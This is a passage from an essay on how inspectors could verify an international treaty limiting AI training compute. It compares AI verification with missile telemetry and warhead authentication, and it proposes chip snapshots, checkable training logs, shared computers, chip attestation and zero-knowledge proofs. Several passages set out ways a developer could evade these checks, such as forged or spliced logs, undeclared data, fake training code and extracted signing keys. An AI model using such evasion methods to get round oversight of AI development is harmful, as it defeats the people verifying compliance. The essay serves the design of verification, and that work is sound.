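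Inspectors can also start from the hardware. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can do about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so training Chinchilla on one chip at that rate would have taken about 6,700 days. Multiplying that daily figure by the number of chips and the days they worked gives the most computation they could have done. The actual amount is usually lower because chips rarely run at full speed. If the maximum is below the treaty's limit, the inspectors don't need to ask anything else.

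| Log entry | Evidence about a computing limit | What it reveals about methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used, start and stop times | Upper limit on operations | Little |
| Parameters and tokens | Total operations | Their ratio, which may be the secret |
| Learning rate (how far each step adjusts the weights) and similar settings | None | A great deal |
| List and order of the training data | Number of tokens | The mixture of sources |
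| Progress measurements | Almost none | How well the method works |
| Saved copies of the model | None directly, but they help to test the rest of the log | They contain the weights |

Inspectors checking a limit need only the total, so the first row would be enough, and they would never see the two numbers that revealed Chinchilla's rule. But a developer can easily enter a false stop time. To verify the first row, inspectors need the data, the settings and the saved copies, which are the entries the developer most wants to hide.

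### Tapes of missile tests

Missile tests produce a similar record called telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during flight. START I required each side to broadcast these measurements and, with narrow exceptions, not to encrypt them. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, also required the testing side to send the other side tapes of the broadcast within 65 days of each flight. A summary of each tape had to identify any gaps and explain them where possible.

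START I limited how much weight missiles could carry, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that telemetry helped check compliance. The same engine accelerates a lighter load faster, so analysts who knew a missile's acceleration could estimate its load. They could also count how often the missile manoeuvred to release a dummy warhead.

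The protocol separated evidence from methods in a way that an AI treaty could copy. The testing side had to describe the layout of the data stream, except for data that the warheads themselves sent. It had to explain how to convert readings into physical quantities only where the other side needed them to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of warheads. The other side received the remaining readings without that explanation. The testing side also supplied a finished acceleration profile with at least five readings a second.

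The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* let each side send original tapes or copies, on reels that fitted the playback machines the two governments had supplied to each other. If a tape was incomplete or too poor in quality to use, the testing side had to explain why or, if possible, send a new one. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred each side from publishing the other's data without agreement.

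New START required much less. Each side shared telemetry from the same number of launches, up to five a year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission settled on one launch per side for each year from 2012 to 2019. The telemetry annex, published on a US Government website, allowed any recording medium that a side had demonstrated to the other and excluded all data from the warheads. Each side could encrypt telemetry from launches that it did not intend to consider sharing.

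Russia had wanted to drop the telemetry exchange. It was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. The Americans also needed the data less than before, because New START didn't limit how much weight a missile could carry and its warhead counts weren't based on tests. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, said the United States could verify the treaty without telemetry. The two governments kept a small exchange mainly for the sake of openness.

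An AI treaty would probably meet the Russian objection again, since the developer with the newest methods would reveal the most by handing over its logs. New START would also be a poor model for catching cheats, because a developer that could choose which run to share would pick an uninformative one. START I covered nearly every flight, and forging a tape was risky because the other side could record the broadcast with its own antennas and compare the two.

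### Proposals for checkable training records

Training runs don't broadcast anything on purpose. Shavit proposed making the chips themselves keep a record that inspectors could compare with the developer's log:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it where the developer can't alter it. The developer keeps the copy.
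2. For every run, the developer keeps a "training transcript" with the settings, the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in the run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then check that the training it describes would have led to that snapshot.
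5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that a developer can't train on chips the inspectors have never heard of.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew when the next one was due could load a compliant model just before it. A developer that didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check. Training PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took the equivalent of about 29,600 days on one H100 chip. A developer with 100,000 H100s could repeat that run in a month using about 1 per cent of them. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run all month has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. A chip picked at random would therefore have about a 0.94 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspectors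 would have to check 245 chips that month for a 90 per cent chance of finding some. For a run 50 times larger, they would need to check only about five. These odds apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from early in an illegal run looks the same as one from a legal run.

Shavit's plan works only if inspectors can tell a real transcript from a forgery. In a simple forgery, the developer could take the finished illegal model and declare it to be the random starting point of a short, legal run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this by making the developer calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing one letter of the data produces completely different starting weights and a different order, so the developer can't choose either to fit a transcript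 it forges later.

Inspectors can then check the log against the checkpoints, because a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than new text. This advantage fades as training goes on. If the log places certain articles between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the sixth should be noticeably better than the fifth at predicting those articles. Checking a 1 per cent sample of the data would take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. Inspectors also measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints and repeat any suspicious stretch of training to see whether they get a similar result.

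Choi and colleagues tried several forgeries on a small language model with 124 million parameters:

- When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier text.
- Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump kept the usual progress measurements looking normal, but the invented checkpoints had no memory of the text that had supposedly produced them.
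- The memory test could also expose a log that listed more data than the model had trained on.
- The memory test missed extra, undeclared data, since inspectors can't test text they don't know about. When the extra data made up half as much again as one stretch of the run, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the forgery.

Undeclared data matters most for a limit on computing power, because training on it uses undeclared computing power. The method is weakest at detecting such data. It would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, and a developer might be able to hide more by using a lower learning rate than it reported.

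The defence against invented starting points also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training. The inspectors in these experiments could see all the data, code and weights, and Choi and colleagues left the problem of secrecy for later work.

### What researchers have shown since

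Retraining a stretch of a run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because rounding differences depend on the order in which numbers are added. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. AI chips do many sums in parallel, and the order can vary. Choi and colleagues therefore accepted a result that came close, so a forged record could also pass if it came close enough.

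*Verde* (2025) removes the variation with a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the sums. When two computers get different results for the same training run, the method finds the step where they diverged and then the single operation within that step, so a referee needs to check only that operation. Repeated halving would find one bad step in a million in about 20 comparisons.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used RepOps for the whole training run. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat any step on consumer hardware and get an identical result. An inspector could then check a step by comparing hashes. But the main calculations ran several times slower than with standard software, which a developer racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a graphics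 chip's own rounding on the auditor's computer, so that the developer wouldn't have to slow its training.

Even if an inspector reruns the declared program and gets exactly the declared result, that doesn't prove the program trains a model. Baker and colleagues point out that a program could appear to train while overwriting the weights with finished ones hidden in the "data". Such a program would give the declared result every time. Somebody therefore has to read the code, which exposes the methods. A locked room like the one in the court order would suit this job quite well, because the reader needs to report only whether the program really learns from its data.

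### Keeping the log before inspectors arrive

Only the developer can make most of these records, and only during training. START I dealt with this problem in missile tests by requiring each side to take measurements during the flight and hand them over. An AI treaty would need a similar duty to save the settings, data order and checkpoints of every training run above a certain size. A hundred checkpoints of a model like Kimi K3 would take up at least 156 terabytes, a modest amount for a data centre.

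To prevent a developer from rewriting its log before an inspection, the treaty could require it to send the inspecting side a hash of each day's entries. If the developer later claimed to have lost the log, the inspectors would have nothing to compare with the hashes. Shavit compares refusing to cooperate to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which suggests guilt. Files get lost, so the treaty might allow an explanation, as START I did for bad tapes. Inspectors would find a second loss hard to believe.

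A log can also be accurate but leave out a whole run. To catch this, inspectors can add up the chips' time. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If its logs account for only 7.5 million, it has to explain the other 1.5 million, which would be enough for a training run with more than 200 times the compute of Chinchilla's. The developer might answer that the chips were idle or serving customers.

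Inspectors could test that answer against records the developer doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. This wouldn't help against a secret data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that the snapshots on individual chips were one to five years away.

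Inspectors can already use electricity as a rough substitute for the data a missile broadcasts. When many chips train a model together, they work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when the developer claims to be only answering customers' questions and tries to disguise the training. Over a long run, the test detected most cheating within a day. The meter doesn't reveal the learning rate or the data, so a developer should object to it much less than to handing over the log.

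A determined state would look for ways around all of these checks, and it can learn from published research what to avoid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such work could guide evaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspector visits as possible today, but cites an assessment that the strictest audits, meant to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

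## Proofs made on site instead of copies

If a machine at the site could check a training log against the treaty and display only "pass" or "fail", inspectors would get their answer without seeing the log, so they couldn't leak the developer's methods from it. Nuclear scientists have spent decades trying to build a similar machine for warheads.

### A machine that shows only pass or fail

A state that has agreed to dismantle warheads could take apart dummies and hide the real ones. Inspectors could rule this out by measuring each object, but a good measurement of a warhead would also help a foreign weapons designer. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), a test has to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. By then, fear of leaks had kept such tests out of practical use for more than fifty years.

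An information barrier is a device meant to meet all three requirements. It compares a detector's data with criteria set in advance and shows only a pass or a fail, as the UK government (2010) explained to other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It therefore reveals less than New START's neutron test, where inspectors see the counts, or the OPCW's blinded chemical analysis, which lists the chemicals it identifies.

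From 1996 to 2002 the United States and Russia worked on one with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In this project, the Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA was to verify plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. The device would answer three questions about a closed container:

- Does it hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239?
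- Is there more than an agreed mass of it?

A gamma-ray detector can answer the first two questions, and a neutron detector helps with the third. A computer behind the barrier processes the measurements, which the inspectors never see. The project produced a draft verification agreement, but political interest faded before anyone could use it. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

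In June 2009 Britain and Norway held the first field test of two prototypes they had designed together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make any, so a leak could have broken the treaty as well as revealed a secret. Between 2010 and 2015, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, the project concentrated on how to build equipment that both sides could trust.

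### Who built the machine

The host state could build the device with a hidden switch that makes every object pass, and the inspectors could build one that secretly stores the full measurement. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) defines a check for each side. Authentication gives the inspectors confidence that nobody has tampered with the device, and certification gives the host confidence that it is safe and won't store or send secrets.

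The two checks interfere with each other. To certify the device, the host may need to take it apart, perhaps without the inspectors present, which would give the host a good opportunity to alter it. As a compromise, New START let the host examine the inspectors' radiation detectors for eight hours while the inspectors watched. Those detectors only counted neutrons. A device that measured a warhead in detail would be more complicated and need stricter checks.

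Building more devices than the inspection needs can discourage tampering. Suppose there are ten. The inspectors choose one at random to use, which stays behind because it has measured a warhead, and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has altered one of the ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has altered them all, the inspectors will have nine altered devices to examine.

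This works only if the inspectors can recognise an altered part. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can currently inspect the microscopic circuits of a modern digital chip in full, so its experiment used simple analogue electronics. A beam of neutrons passed through a uranium object, and the circuit measured only selected parts of the neutrons' arrival times, which depend on the type of uranium. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake with high confidence and revealed nothing else about the mixture. The drawback is that somebody has to change the circuit's components to measure anything else.

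Good equipment may not be enough. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain sponsored a rehearsal of warhead dismantlement, with participants playing the different sides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily confidence in the process could be disrupted.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

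Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurement at all. It borrows an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that tested key parts of the method. The full procedure works roughly as follows:

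1. The inspectors pick a warhead from a missile in service to use as a reference, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes.
2. The host privately prepares two identical sets of detectors that already hold some counts. At a spot where a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host preloads 700.
3. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead awaiting dismantlement.
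4. The two sides shine neutrons through both objects. If both are real, every detector reads about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture.

A fake lets through different numbers of neutrons, so the totals are uneven. The host could prepare one set of detectors to suit a fake, but the inspectors have a 50% chance of putting that set behind the real warhead, which would expose the mismatch. If they repeat the test five times, a host who cheats this way has a 1 in 32 chance of not being caught.

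The detectors in the 2016 experiment recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they had no electronics to alter. Inspectors still have to trust that the reference warhead is genuine.

### A computer in a shared room

For AI, the most direct equivalent is to repeat part of the training on a computer that neither side controls alone. Baker and colleagues call it a trusted cluster, and it could work like this:

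1. The inspecting side supplies the chips and operates them. The inspected state controls the room around them. It blocks outside connections, if necessary with metal shielding against radio signals, and makes sure that nobody leaves with a drive.
2. The inspectors choose a stretch of the training run at random, between two saved copies of the model.
3. The developer brings both copies and the code, settings and data for that stretch. The computer hashes these files and compares the results with hashes that the developer filed during the run.
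4. The computer trains the earlier copy on the data, checks whether the result is close to the later copy, and looks for signs of a forged record.
5. The escort watches the screen to make sure that it shows only what it should, and a pass or fail leaves the room.

The inspected state controls only the doors and cables, so it can't easily rig the answer, as it could if it ran the computer itself. The inspecting side could program the chips to keep a copy of the weights, but the copy would be stuck in the room. The inspected state would presumably insist that the chips never leave.

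If the inspecting side doesn't trust the developer's brand of chip, the developer has to convert its code to run on another brand. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating the original chip in software could take about 10,000 times as much computing, which would make it practical only for tiny samples.

A program that only appears to train a model could also get past the shared computer. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the program has the expected three parts, one to measure the model's errors, one to work out how to correct them, and one, perhaps no longer than 10,000 characters, to adjust the weights. Further checks could then focus on the part that measures errors, which has the most room to hide something, so a person would have less code to read, though probably still some.

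*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a more ambitious version that uses a neutral data centre the states build, maintain and guard together. A developer's hardware could automatically encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from each side. The model would then go to the neutral centre for testing, and the inspecting side would release its key once the model had passed. Until then the developer couldn't use a model that might have been very expensive to train, so it would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly.

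A rival government could abuse the same arrangement to delay a competitor's product. If the two sides fell out, the developer might never get its model back. Governments would probably accept the neutral data centre much sooner than the second key.

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed building shared computers as an open problem. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

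### Chips that sign for their work

The developer's own chips could do the reporting instead. A chip that hashes a model as it loads it, and signs the hash, is a simple case. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to everything a chip does:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is the approved version and won't run any other.
2. That software records hashes of the code, data and model that each job uses, and of the result.
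3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that its owner can't read or replace.
4. A counter on the chip goes up by one with every signed record and can never go down. If it reads 412 and the developer produces 411 records, one is missing.
5. The inspectors send the chip a fresh random number, which it includes when it signs the counter's reading. The developer therefore can't send them an old reply.
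6. A test program that both sides have read in advance examines the files in a protected part of the chip and gives a pass or fail.

Leading AI chips already have some of these features. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The method also needs no second computer, and it can cover every job a chip runs rather than a sample.

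The weakness of this technology is that the inspected state owns the chips and has years to attack them. Intel counted 55 flaws that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. In October 2025, American researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract signing keys from Intel's processors. A state that extracted a key could sign any statement it liked.

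Seals and cameras around the chips would make such an attack harder. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. But a flaw in a chip's design is usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Distrust of the other side's chipmakers is harder to remove, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore favour separate, simpler devices on the network cables. The two sides could build these together in an older type of factory, perhaps after several months of concentrated work.

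### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof made purely with mathematics would avoid the argument over hardware. Suppose a treaty limits a training run to 10 million chip-hours:

1. During the run the developer gives the inspecting side a hash of each day's log, mixed with a secret random number.
2. The two sides agree on a short program that adds up the chip-hours in a log and checks whether the total is below 10 million.
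3. The developer runs the program on the real log. Special software turns the calculation into a small file, the proof.
4. The inspectors check the proof against the hashes on their own computer. If it is valid, the developer must have a log that matches the hashes and stays below the limit. The inspectors don't learn the total, the settings or anything else in the log.

The developer can use any computer, since an altered one can't produce a valid proof of a false total except by breaking the mathematics. Checking a proof is quick, but making one usually takes thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself. That is practical for adding up a column of numbers but not, with current methods, for the whole training of a large model, so developers would have to use proofs for small claims and a shared computer for large ones.

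A valid proof also doesn't establish that the log is true. A developer that invents its log at the start can correctly prove that the invented total is below the limit. The inspectors would still need evidence from the chips, the power meter or a repeated stretch of training to connect the log with what happened in the data centre. Sound mathematics also doesn't help if the developer can prepare for the test, as shown by the audits that Luck and colleagues broke.

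### When a pass or fail isn't enough

A missile inspector who has a doubt can describe it in the report. But if a machine shows only "fail", the inspectors don't know whether the cause is cheating, a rounding difference or a corrupted file, and the developer may not know either.

Baker and colleagues would deal with this in stages. The inspectors would ask for an explanation, then test more of the suspicious run. If that didn't help, the tests could return longer answers, and a few people could read the records directly, starting with the developer's own employees. In an emergency, the inspecting side could demand that the developer switch off its chips while the investigation continued.

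Each stage reveals some of the developer's confidential information. A pass or fail result reveals only one bit, but a few kilobytes could describe a training method, so the longer answers should be rare.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspectors choose the questions. An inspector trying to learn a secret setting could ask whether it lies in the upper half of its likely range, then whether it lies in the upper half of what remains, and so on. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of that range. The treaty should limit the number of tests and have both sides approve the program that runs them. The inspectors can keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare for them.

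Resolving some doubts will require an investigator who can use each result to decide what to test next. Baker and colleagues mention that volunteers could do this in physical isolation, which would at least delay any leak of what they remember. An AI system could do it instead, and its memory can be wiped afterwards. In 2025 this was a suggestion for the future, but AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The inspecting side would have to protect the system's weights inside the inspected state's building, and the inspected state would want to know what the system had been told to look for.

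Some ambiguities will remain, as they did at missile bases. Persbo and Bjorningstad, writing about warheads, call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand" and conclude that verifiers have to accept some uncertainty. A treaty can allow for this by adding a third result, "inconclusive", and requiring inspectors to report it when it applies.

### What the proposals and governments offer

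Writers on AI treaties have thought hard about data but much less about photographs, notebooks and signed reports. Baker and colleagues describe who guards the door of the shared room and what operators may carry out of it, but they set no rules for these records, perhaps because they leave open which organisation would do the inspecting. Harack and colleagues concentrate on hashes and test results that could pass safely between the two sides.

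The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves much of its detail to annexes that governments would finish later. It compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles inspection details with the IAEA. Rules on records could go into such an annex, as they did under New START. The risk is that negotiators agree on the limits first and then find that no developer will accept the inspections.

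Governments are further behind. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027, and the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards. The announcement doesn't mention inspections, or what the experts could see, record or publish. For now Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

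CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief in which the United Nations' scientific advisers call for ways to check how developers train and test their models without harming confidentiality or competition.

States may refuse any access, as Russia did when it closed its missile bases to American inspectors. A shared computer can't help if nobody is allowed to install it. A treaty can count a refusal as a sign of guilt, but only if the state has signed it. Without inspections, other countries would have to rely on their intelligence services.

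Proofs made on site could still make refusal less attractive. A government can reasonably object to foreign officers reading its developers' code, but it has less reason to object if only a pass or fail leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the ideal technology where it doesn't exist yet. Governments that want to keep inspectors out of the files therefore have a reason to fund that technology.

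### A specimen clause on records

The following text is an illustration that no government has proposed. It assumes a treaty that limits the computing power used for training. It lets inspectors keep private notebooks because only one person, the code reader, would see anything worth copying.

1. Model weights, source code and training logs shall stay at the inspection site. Inspectors may test them only on the shared computer.
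2. The inspecting side shall supply and operate the shared computer. The inspected state shall control the room and everything that enters or leaves it. Drives and memory cards shall stay in the room after the inspection, under both sides' seals.
3. Both sides shall approve the test program in advance. For each test the inspectors may take away, on paper, the result (pass, fail or inconclusive) and the hashes of the program and the files tested.
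4. One person whom both sides accept may read the source code in a closed room. That person shall take no notes out, shall report only whether the program trains the declared model, and shall not work for an AI developer for two years afterwards.
5. The escort shall take photographs at the inspectors' request, with a camera that stays at the site. Each side shall receive a print. No photograph may show a screen, except to record a test result.
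6. Inspectors' handwritten notes are inviolable. Electronic devices and copies of model weights are not.
7. If a test leaves an ambiguity, the inspected state shall explain it within 48 hours. If the inspectors still have doubts, they may run up to five more tests or request one page of further output. The escort may read that page before it leaves the site.
8. The inspection report shall list every result, hash and photograph, every test that the inspected state refused and every open question. The inspected state may add comments but may not delete anything. Both sides shall sign the report before the inspectors leave.
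9. Neither side may publish the report without the other's consent, but either may announce that a question remains open.
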